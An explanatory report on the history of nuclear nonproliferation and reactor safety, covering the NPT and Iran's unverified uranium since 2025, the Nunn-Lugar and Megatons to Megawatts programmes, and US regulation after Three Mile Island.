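Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they broke no promise under it. All three had powerful enemies and no security guarantee they trusted. Each also benefited at some point because a great power put other priorities ahead of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. France sold Israel its reactor, and the United States settled for Israel keeping its weapons secret. The United States also overlooked much of Pakistan's programme during the Afghan war. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main rule. The exemption showed other countries that a large enough state could stay outside the treaty and eventually take part in nuclear trade as if it had joined.

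North Korea is the only state that has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. It joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. According to CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. No one has shown otherwise, but North Korea separated some of its plutonium while it was still a member. The treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice, and by then the state may already have most of what it needs to build a bomb.

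### Iran since 2025

Iran has tested every part of this system. Under a 2015 agreement, it accepted tight limits on enrichment and close inspection in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran then gradually broke the limits and enriched uranium to 60 percent, far beyond what its power reactor needs.

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. The IAEA estimated that when the attack began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency reported in September 2026 that it could not establish how much remained or where it was, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The IAEA aims to detect a loss of such material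 within a month, but by November 2026 inspectors had been unable to check it for 17 months.

A second war began on 28 February 2026. In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end it, and the IAEA's director expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters, *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections*, 2026). They have not gone ahead at the bombed sites. The only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Iran cites security concerns as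 a reason for refusing access, and also objects to an American reward for information about its programme (EconoTimes, November 2026).

The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, which set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium. It also ended the inspections that had shown where the existing enriched uranium was. Whether the setback was worth the loss of inspections depends on how much of that uranium survived, which nobody outside Iran knows.

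The dispute also caused the treaty's five-yearly review conference, which closed in New York on 22 May 2026, to end without agreement. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on Iran's inspected facilities. Diplomats had already cut passages on North Korea and on a Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine, apparently to satisfy Russia. The president of the conference, Do Hung Viet, never put the text to a decision. When he sought agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

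A third failure in a row may do less damage than Viet suggested when he called it "disastrous for this regime". Earlier conferences failed too, the final documents bind nobody, and, as the UN's disarmament chief pointed out after the meeting, all the treaty's obligations remain in force. The Iranian argument is more dangerous, because it could persuade a government that never cared about a conference document. Two nuclear-armed states attacked sites under IAEA safeguards, while nobody has bombed North Korea since it left the treaty and tested a weapon.

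## What did paying to secure weapons and material achieve?

Inspections, sanctions and security guarantees depend on a government controlling its own weapons and uranium. In 1991 nobody could be sure of that in the Soviet Union. Hardliners attempted a coup in August, the country broke up in December, and its nuclear weapons ended up in four new states: Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The United States responded by paying to remove or destroy weapons and to guard what was left.

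### Uranium in a bag of apples

The Soviet Union never kept complete accounts of its highly enriched uranium and plutonium. It relied on guards and remote sites to keep outsiders away, and on the Communist state's control over its citizens to prevent theft by insiders, according to *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*, a report for Congress (Woolf, 2001). That control was gone by 1992. The Center for Public Integrity (2015), an American investigative newsroom, reported that some plants stopped paying their guards and scientists, and had no seals, badge systems or computerised records of what they held.

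In 1994 a machinist at a fuel factory in Elektrostal, near Moscow, told police he had carried 3 kg of weapons-grade uranium out of the front gate in a pair of protective gloves. A relative, a butcher, kept it in a jar in his refrigerator while he and two friends looked for buyers at open-air markets. A metalworker at the same factory took out another 1.7 kg in a bag of apples. Security officers arrested him only in June 1995, after hearing that he was trying to sell it.

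### How the Nunn-Lugar programme worked

In November 1991 Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million of its own budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The programme took its name from its sponsors, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

The United States first needed an "umbrella agreement" with each country, which gave American staff legal protection and settled customs rules. A second agreement set the budget and duties for each project. The Pentagon notified Congress at least 15 days before committing money, and hired American companies to do the work. The recipients got equipment and services instead of cash. American officials had the right to audit how the recipients used the aid, but had not carried out any audits by 1994.

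The programme started slowly. The first Bush administration thought it premature, and the umbrella agreement with Ukraine came only in October 1993. After three years the United States had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion Congress had provided. The first deliveries included bulletproof blankets and safer rail cars for moving warheads.

The results eventually became substantial, as the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) records.

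| Item | Number around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Long-range land-based missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |

The programme also paid for better security at 24 warhead storage sites and for 616 train shipments of warheads. *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 2003 review by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, put the cost of all such American programmes in the former Soviet Union at $6.4 billion over the first decade. That is about $640 million a year, while the Pentagon was spending roughly $8 billion a year on its own long-range nuclear forces.

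The warhead figure counts warheads that were deactivated, which means taken out of service, not necessarily destroyed. Russia insisted on dismantling its warheads itself, and no American verified that it did.

Some members of Congress objected that the aid was "freeing up other money" for new Russian missiles. Nunn replied that Russia could not turn equipment for a specific job into cash. But the equipment could still free up money if Russia would otherwise have paid for the work itself. Clinton administration officials accepted that Russia probably could have scrapped the missiles covered by START I without aid, but argued that American help made the job faster and safer. The objection is weaker for uranium stores, because Russian officials gave securing them a low priority and planned to spend little on it.

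The United States also gave research grants to weapons scientists. In 1995, GAO found that some of the recipients still worked at weapons institutes. The State Department replied that the grants were meant to supplement the scientists' pay so that they would not sell their skills abroad. That was a sensible aim, but we can't measure how well the grants achieved it, because nobody knows how many scientists would otherwise have gone to work for countries such as Libya or Iran.

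### Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus

On paper, Ukraine inherited the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, Kazakhstan the fourth and Belarus the eighth. All three agreed in 1992 to send the weapons to Russia but then hesitated, partly because they could not afford to dismantle the missiles and bases. The Clinton administration promised to help with the cost. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, Kazakhstan became free of nuclear weapons in April 1995 and Ukraine in June 1996. Belarus followed that November.

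GAO judged in 1995 that the aid delivered so far had made little material difference. According to Woolf, the administration replied that the promise of aid had changed political decisions before most of the equipment arrived. This is plausible, since cost was one of the three governments' stated objections. By the end of 2000 the United States had spent about $685 million on the three countries. That was a low price for avoiding three more nuclear states, although the money was only part of the bargain. Ukraine also received reactor fuel from Russia, and in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to attack it.

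Russia broke that promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Many Ukrainians now regret giving up the weapons, and Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about persuading them to. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, had argued in 1993 that Ukraine would need nuclear weapons to deter Russia.

In 1994, however, Ukraine had no working deterrent to give up. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine had no plants to make or renew warheads. Taking control of the weapons would have required years of expensive work while Russia was hostile and Western aid was at risk. If Ukraine had got through those years, the weapons might well have prevented the invasion, so the regret is understandable. The weakest part of the bargain was the memorandum, which did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. Other governments will probably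 ask for much more before they give up a nuclear weapon.

### Selling 20,000 warheads' worth of uranium

The largest reduction in weapons material came from a commercial sale. Thomas Neff, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in October 1991 that Russia dilute the uranium from scrapped warheads and sell it as fuel for American power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in February 1993, and over the next 20 years Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Allowing 25 kg for each warhead,

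500,000 kg ÷ 25 kg = 20,000 warheads.

This is a measure of the material, not a count of warheads taken apart, because designs use different amounts.

*The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, by former Russian officials Pavlov and Rybachenkov, describes how the plants turned 500 tonnes of weapons uranium into reactor fuel. They mixed it, as a gas, with uranium enriched to 1.5 percent. If the weapons uranium was 90 percent uranium-235, it contained 450 tonnes of uranium-235, and about 14,700 tonnes of the weaker uranium added another 220 tonnes. The resulting 15,200 tonnes of fuel contained 670 tonnes of uranium-235, or 4.4 percent, a normal level for power reactors. Anyone who wanted to use it in a bomb would have to enrich it again. American inspectors, and later remote instruments, measured the flow and enrichment in the two pipes going into the mixer and the one coming out.

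The American buyer, a state company that Congress later privatised, sold the fuel to power companies, which used it to generate up to a tenth of American electricity. Centrus Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts* puts the programme's value at $8 billion, "at no cost to taxpayers". Centrus is the buyer's successor, so it has an interest in describing the programme this way. Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned as much as $17 billion. Their figure is probably higher because it includes natural uranium that Russia sold separately.

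Because power companies paid, the purchase, unlike Nunn-Lugar, did not depend on Congress voting money every year. The deal also gave Russia a strong reason to continue. It gave work to four enrichment plants, and in 1999 the sales brought in almost 3 percent of the federal government's revenue. That year nationalists in the Russian parliament called the price robbery and proposed withdrawing. Officials from three ministries defended the deal, and parliament rejected the proposal.

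Commercial problems also nearly ended the deal. The 1996 law that privatised the buyer restricted American sales of the natural uranium that Russia expected to be paid for, and deliveries later stopped for more than six months. They resumed in August 1999, after the two governments agreed that Russia could take back an equivalent amount of natural uranium and sell it elsewhere. Buying material also works only while the owner is willing to sell, and Russia declined to extend the deal beyond 2013, although Western experts thought it had about 700 tonnes of highly enriched uranium left.

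A similar plan for plutonium had no paying customer, because reactor fuel made from plutonium costs more than ordinary fuel. Under a 2000 agreement, the United States and Russia were each supposed to dispose of 34 tonnes, largely at government expense. The United States abandoned its half-built fuel plant in 2018, and Russia withdrew from the agreement in October 2025.

### Emptying research reactors

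Many research reactors ran on highly enriched uranium that the United States or the Soviet Union had supplied, and some were at universities or institutes with few guards. The remedy is to convert the reactor to less enriched fuel and ship the old fuel to a country that can protect or dilute it. In 1998 the United States and Britain moved about 4 kg from a reactor outside Tbilisi, Georgia, to Scotland. In 1994 an American team had already flown 600 kg, enough for 24 bombs at 25 kg each, out of a poorly secured fuel factory in Kazakhstan.

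In 2009 President Obama set a goal of securing the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years. About 50 governments sent leaders or ministers to nuclear security summits in Washington (2010), Seoul (2012), The Hague (2014) and Washington again (2016). The summits produced few binding rules and were useful mainly because each leader was expected to bring a promise and report on it at the next meeting. Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up its highly enriched uranium, and the last of it left in March 2012, days before the Seoul summit. In 2022 Russian shells hit an institute in Kharkiv that had held some of that uranium.

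Removing weapons-usable material is the most convincing result in this field, because material can't be stolen from a site that no longer holds it. In the early 1990s, about 52 countries held at least a kilogram of such material. By May 2021 the number was 22, including the United States, according to GAO figures in ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA and Defense Department efforts to secure nuclear material overlap, GAO finds*.

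The summits did much less about military stocks, which make up most of the world's supply. Russia boycotted the last one, and no comparable series of meetings has replaced them. Political attention had begun to fade earlier. Nikitin and Woolf (2014) note in *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* that Obama's own budget requests for 2013 to 2015 cut the main removal programme. Officials said lower spending could reflect finished work, while outside critics saw a change of priorities.

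### What the seizures can show

If better security prevented theft, police should have found less stolen material. The Center for Public Integrity published a list of seizures compiled by Lyudmila Zaitseva, a researcher at the University of Salzburg. These are its totals for highly enriched uranium and plutonium in each period.

| Period | Seizures | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1995 | 12 | 15.6 kg | 4.5 kg |
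| 1999–2000 | 2 | 3.7 kg | 3.7 kg |
| 2001–2011 | 5 | 0.27 kg | about 0.17 kg |

The drop is steep, but it came too early for American money to explain most of it. All but one of the seizures above a kilogram had happened by June 1995, when the Energy Department's main programme for securing material was just starting. (Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), summarising an IAEA fact sheet, dates the last such seizure to 1994, in which case American money would explain even less of the drop.) Amateur thieves may have learned that the buyers were usually police officers. The absence of large seizures since then is consistent with better security or more careful smugglers, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded.

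Thieves probably took some material before security improved. Police seized small samples of very similar uranium in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and Moldova in 2011, each time from people who said they could supply more. American and French scientists traced all three to one stockpile, and American officials believe the uranium came from the Mayak plant in the Urals. American intelligence officials told the Center for Public Integrity that a bomb's worth might be missing. A Rosatom official dismissed this as "a question out of spy plots". The samples alone can't show whether that much is missing. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert at Harvard, pointed out that a thief could have swept hundreds of them off a laboratory shelf into a suitcase, in which case there may never have been a larger stolen stock.

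### What the auditors found

The Energy Department first expected to secure 80 to 100 buildings in seven years for $400 million. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* reported in 2000 that both the number of buildings and the cost had grown. By 2003 the department had helped protect 32 percent of Russia's weapons-usable material.

Official totals overstated the progress. GAO found in 2007 that the department counted a building as "secured" after only limited upgrades, even when it planned more. Russia also kept Americans out of two sites that held vast amounts of material. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2010) reported considerable progress on site security, but much less on moving material into fewer buildings and converting Russian research reactors.

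The fullest assessment is GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020), which covers 25 Russian sites. American teams had rated each site's ability to keep its security working on its own, in areas such as training, maintenance and testing. Between the 2010 review and the last ratings, mostly from 2012 to 2014, the number of high scores rose by about half and the number of low scores fell by about half. Many sites still had low scores, and some of the early cameras and monitors were already obsolete.

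These ratings are better evidence than a count of fences because they measure whether people were using and maintaining the equipment, but they don't measure theft. Sites that once had no reliable records gained inventories, seals and radiation detectors at the doors, which would have made it much harder to walk out with uranium in a pair of gloves. The risk almost certainly fell, but there is no good way to estimate how much.

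### How cooperation with Russia ended

By 2012 Russia could pay for its own security and no longer wanted American contractors at sensitive military sites. It let the umbrella agreement expire in June 2013, which ended the work on missiles and warheads. Projects at sites run by Rosatom, the state nuclear company, continued under a narrower agreement until December 2014, when Russia stopped nearly all of them in response to American sanctions over Ukraine. At one site, several kilometres of new fencing, guard towers and sensors were still unfinished.

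Congress has largely banned new spending on nuclear security in Russia since the 2015 budget. The energy secretary may waive the ban, but by 2020 no secretary had done so, and Congress had limited waivers to urgent nuclear threats. The ban has also stopped most training and exchanges between specialists, which cost little and would help Americans learn something about the state of the sites. But lifting the ban might change nothing, since Russia has set its own conditions for talks and refused to let GAO interview its officials.

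Independent experts told GAO in 2020 that Russian sites had probably kept up their defences against outsiders, but were probably not protecting their material adequately from their own staff. The thieves at Elektrostal were insiders. A 2013 estimate put Russia's stock at no less than 617 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 120 tonnes of plutonium, enough for nearly 40,000 bombs at 25 kg of uranium or 8 kg of plutonium each. There is no public sign that American teams have returned to check on this material.

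Work continues in other countries. In April 2026 Kazakh officials and the IAEA discussed diluting the highly enriched fuel of two research reactors, according to the National Nuclear Center of Kazakhstan's *The latest meeting of the working group* (2026). The United States has also neglected some of the uranium it exported. GAO identified 11 foreign sites, together holding more than 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium, where no American team had checked security in over 20 years.

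## How did US regulators make reactors safer?

The main safety task at a power reactor is keeping water on the hot fuel, whereas protecting uranium stores and warheads mostly means keeping thieves away. In the United States, reactor owners, mostly electric utilities, do this job under licences from a federal agency. Until 1975 that agency was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress had also told to get reactors built.

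The two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC gave a group of utilities a permit to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, although its panel of outside safety experts had reservations. The strain grew in the late 1960s, when utilities ordered dozens of reactors much larger than any then running. According to Walker and Wellock, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent.

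### The emergency-cooling dispute

Larger cores produce more decay heat, but manufacturers had not enlarged their containment buildings to match. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that an accident in a large reactor could breach the containment if the emergency cooling failed. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which forces water into the core if a pipe breaks, but engineers had very little experimental evidence that it would work.

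In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 12 feet for a real one. They let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the same break. This did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. But nobody had predicted the result, which cast doubt on the calculations that the AEC relied on to license reactors.

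The AEC tried to keep the tests quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. In June 1971 it hastily issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat a reactor could generate. The Union of Concerned Scientists called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and some scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared the group's doubts. Public hearings opened in early 1972 and took up 135 days over a year and a half, during which the public could watch the AEC's experts disagree with one another. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim rules.

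A larger test reactor was meant to settle whether the cooling equipment would work, but the AEC diverted money from it to a new type of reactor that it was keen to develop. When the test reactor finally ran a cooling test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than the calculations had predicted. The AEC had probably been right that the equipment would work, but it had licensed reactors for years without good evidence.

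Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with safety as its main job. Critics had compared the AEC, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to a fox guarding a henhouse. President Nixon, however, wanted a new agency in order to license reactors faster after the Arab oil embargo. Walker and Wellock judge that promotional goals were less likely to override safety decisions at the NRC than at the AEC. But the NRC kept the AEC's working assumption that the accident to worry about was a break in a large pipe.

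### How to calculate the chance of a meltdown

The AEC had long been able to estimate how much harm a reactor accident might do, but not how likely one was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a 1957 estimate that an accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The AEC polled experts, who put the chance at about one in a million per reactor-year, but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

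In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead a better study of reactor accident risks. The NRC published his team's *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400, in 1975. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants.

The method uses event trees. An analyst starts with something going wrong, asks in order whether each safeguard works, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. Suppose that a valve sticks open about once in 100 reactor-years and lets cooling water escape. The emergency pumps fail to start 1 time in 1,000. If they do start, the operators mistakenly turn them off 1 time in 100. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

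| After the valve sticks open | Calculation | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps start and operators leave them on, so the core is safe | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Pumps start but operators turn them off, so the core is damaged | 0.01 × 0.999 × 0.01 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Pumps do not start, so the core is damaged | 0.01 × 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last two rows add up to a core damage frequency of about once in 9,000 reactor-years. If the containment then fails 1 time in 100, a large release of radioactivity happens about once in 900,000 reactor-years. In this tree, operator error causes about ten times as much core damage as pump failure, so spending on better training would help far more than spending on another pump.

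The pump figure comes from a second diagram, a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If a plant has two pumps that each fail 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as a fire in a shared cable tray, both fail about 1 time in 1,000. In March 1975 a technician at Browns Ferry set fire to cable insulation while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

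Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, more often than many experts had assumed. They also estimated that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. Small leaks, equipment upsets and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks that had taken up the cooling hearings.

The executive summary attracted more attention than those findings. It put a nearby resident's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, far below the risk from lightning. This figure counted only deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. Critics also thought the study had missed many ways an accident could happen.

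The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. According to *Reports Summary Wash 1400*, the group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed the error ranges were "greatly understated". It still praised the method for making the study of reactor safety more rational. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's executive summary. This was a reasonable response to the summary, but it also made it easier to neglect the study's warning about small leaks, and a small leak destroyed a reactor ten weeks later.

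### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island accident began in the same way as an earlier one at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio on 24 September 1977. The Davis-Besse reactor lost its normal supply of feedwater, pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and stuck. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. Like the operators at Three Mile Island, his crew cut back the emergency cooling at first, but after about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and blocked the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent power, so there was little decay heat and the fuel was unharmed.

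Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island, understood the danger. One of them, Bert Dunn, warned in a February 1978 memo that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core. He wanted the company to tell operators when it was safe to turn off the emergency cooling. Colleagues raised a technical question about his advice, nobody settled it, and the company did not send the instructions. An NRC inspector, James Creswell, also pursued the Davis-Besse event and got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners less than a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

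On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island had been in commercial service for three months and was running at nearly full power.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, so the reactor could no longer get rid of its heat normally. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed, and it took the operators eight minutes to notice.
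2. Pressure rose, the relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should then have closed. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
3. A control-room light suggested that the valve was closed. In fact the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.
4. The emergency cooling started by itself after two minutes. The operators saw the water level rising in a tank connected to the reactor and thought there was too much water in the system, which their training had taught them to avoid. Steam forming in the reactor was actually pushing the water up. They cut the emergency flow to a trickle.
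5. The main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam mixed with water. By 5:41 the operators had turned them all off. The top of the core soon boiled dry.
6. At about 6:20 somebody closed a second valve and stopped the leak. The crew did not restore steady cooling until that evening.

About half the core melted. The containment held, and of the 66 million curies of iodine-131 in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. But for several days nobody could tell the public what was happening. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor vessel might explode, until his staff worked out that there was too little oxygen for that. By then many residents had fled, and in all about 144,000 left over five days.

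### What the inquiries blamed

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. Its October 1979 report concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor, and that the fundamental problems were with people. The commission looked well beyond the operators on shift, blaming poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It also criticised the NRC and the industry for believing that reactors were already safe enough. The commission wanted a single administrator to replace the NRC's five commissioners. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more power.

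The NRC's own inquiry, led by an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, reported in January 1980, ten months after the accident, and was at least as harsh. It described the NRC as an agency that nobody was really managing. It also estimated that the core would have started to melt within another 30 to 60 minutes if the leak had continued. In the 1980s, researchers put cameras into the reactor and found that much of the core had already melted, so the inquiry, though thorough, had underestimated the damage.

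Both inquiries concluded that the industry and its regulator had made the operators' mistake likely. This is persuasive because a different crew had made the same mistake at Davis-Besse. Both crews were trained and misread the same instruments in the same way, so replacing the operators would not have solved the problem.

### New rules for every plant

The NRC stopped issuing operating licences after the Three Mile Island accident and did not grant another full-power licence until August 1980. Nearly finished plants earned nothing while they waited, so their owners had a strong reason to cooperate. In 1980 the NRC published an action plan and then a list of changes that owners had to make, with deadlines. Many of the changes addressed what had gone wrong in the accident. Control rooms had to show whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Each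 shift needed an adviser with engineering training. Under new emergency procedures, operators could respond to what they observed, such as falling pressure, without first working out what kind of accident was happening.

Training and licensing tests for operators became stricter, with more practice on simulators. The NRC also set up an office to study reports from every plant, because malfunctions like those at Three Mile Island had happened elsewhere and nobody had put the information together. (The industry set up its own inspectors in the same year as the accident.)

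The AEC had tried resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time, at two sites because occasional visits from regional offices were superficial. The NRC expanded the scheme in 1977, and after the accident it put at least two inspectors at each site. The hours NRC staff spent checking on plants had doubled by the early 1980s. But more inspection did not always mean better inspection. When the South Texas plant had a long shutdown in the 1990s, the NRC found that its earlier inspection reports already contained evidence of many of the problems, but nobody had used that evidence properly in judging the plant as a whole.

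The rule on emergency planning unintentionally gave state and local officials a way to try to block plants they opposed. It required owners to plan with them for an evacuation within 10 miles of a plant, and they could refuse to take part. New York did this at Shoreham, on Long Island, and the plant never entered commercial service. Massachusetts tried it at Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided to assume that officials would help in a real emergency, and Seabrook opened in 1990.

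Poor maintenance was harder to fix by requiring specific equipment. The NRC estimated in 1985 that poor maintenance had directly caused more than 35 percent of the abnormal events of the previous decade. That year Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater again, partly because its owner had not tested or maintained backup pumps. The industry insisted that it could improve by itself, but in 1991 the NRC required plants to have an adequate maintenance programme.

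### Losing all power

The 1988 station blackout rule required plant owners to show that they could keep the core cool for a set time, typically four or eight hours, after losing both outside electricity and their emergency diesel generators. Rasmussen's team had identified such a blackout as one of the main dangers. The required time depended on how reliable the diesels were and how quickly the local grid was likely to recover. Some plants needed only a study, new procedures and training, while others had to add equipment.

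The NRC estimated that the rule would cost owners about $60 million for 100 reactors, or $600,000 each on average. It expected to spare the public 145,000 person-rem of radiation over the remaining life of the plants. (One person-rem is a dose of one rem to one person.) That works out at

$60,000,000 ÷ 145,000 = about $410 per person-rem,

compared with the $1,000 that the NRC was then willing to have owners spend. A common rule of thumb is one fatal cancer for every 2,000 person-rem, so the rule would prevent about 70 deaths at a little over $800,000 each. The estimate did not count the cost of cleaning up a wrecked reactor, which would have made the rule look better still.

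In 2003 NRC staff calculated that the rule had lowered the frequency of core damage from blackouts by about 3 in 100,000 per reactor-year, slightly more than the agency had predicted. This was a large reduction, since the median frequency of core damage from all causes at American reactors was about 5 in 100,000. But the staff had to rely on plant risk models, because no American reactor had suffered core damage in a blackout before or after 1988. The rule also assumed that power would return within hours, which the NRC had to revisit after Fukushima.

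Also in 1988, the NRC asked every owner to look for weaknesses in its own reactors. Owners responded with 74 risk assessments covering 106 reactors. John Gaertner and Doug True describe the results in an industry paper attached to Markley (2001), *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*. Many of the largest risks were specific to one plant and cheap to reduce. At some plants, for example, a single flood could have disabled both sets of safety equipment. Others had pumps whose seals would leak without cooling, so a power failure could also cause a loss of water. Owners made nearly all of the resulting changes voluntarily, though they might not have looked for weaknesses without the NRC's request.

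### Fewer shutdowns and lower estimates

Gaertner and True report that between 1992 and 2000 the average estimated core damage frequency fell by nearly two-thirds. Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell by more than three-quarters, and the rate of events that the NRC considered significant fell by about 90 percent. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022), the number of significant events had stayed near zero for more than 25 years, and reactors activated their safety systems less than once a year on average, excluding tests.

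The counts of shutdowns and significant events are stronger evidence than the core damage estimates because they record what happened. Gaertner and True attribute the lower estimates partly to a better understanding of the risks.

The NRC's research staff are also fairly cautious. Thaggard, in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants*, reviewed 51 measures of safety. Eight had clearly improved, including shutdowns, accident precursors and estimated core damage frequency, while 32 showed no trend. Most of the gains came before 2000. Thaggard warns that the core damage estimates cover only accidents that begin inside the plant. External events, such as earthquakes, can add significantly to the risk. Only one measure had worsened, the time it takes to restore outside power after losing it. Plants were losing outside power less often, but a longer loss is more likely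 to outlast a plant's batteries.

The Union of Concerned Scientists had attacked the estimates more broadly in 2000, in a report called *Failing the Grade*. It argued that the risk studies:

- assumed that plants met all safety requirements, although the NRC recorded more than a thousand violations a year;
- assumed no design faults, although owners reported hundreds a year;
- ignored damage from ageing, although worn-out materials had killed four workers;
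- treated the reactor's pressure vessel as unable to fail, although radiation had made the one at Yankee Rowe, in Massachusetts, brittle enough to close the plant;
- assumed that workers made far fewer mistakes than they really did.

It added that the studies covered only the chance of an accident and not the harm one would do.

Gaertner and True were not directly answering this report, but their account of the method addresses some of its criticism. Analysts take failure rates from operating experience, so the rates should include any extra failures caused by worn or badly maintained pumps. The studies also model human error, and many of the violations had little to do with keeping the core cool. But past pump failures can't reveal a design fault that has not yet caused one. The critics were largely right about consequences, since most plant studies stop at the release of radioactivity and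 do not estimate deaths.

Their point about pressure vessels soon looked stronger. In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but had let the owner wait until February. NRC analysts later estimated that the hole had about a 6 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage. That made it one of the worst American accident precursors since Three Mile Island, while nearly all the indicators were improving.

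### What else could explain the improvement?

Experience must have helped. The reactor wrecked at Three Mile Island was almost new. Very few reactors started up in the United States after 1990, so by 2000 nearly all US reactors were past the problems of their early years. Ageing makes reactors less safe, but probably more slowly than experience makes them safer.

Closing weak plants can't explain much of the fall in average core damage frequency. Owners permanently shut eight reactors between late 1992 and 1998. If those eight were among the 106 in the risk studies, their closure alone would have cut the average to a third only if they had been about 28 times as likely to suffer core damage as the rest.

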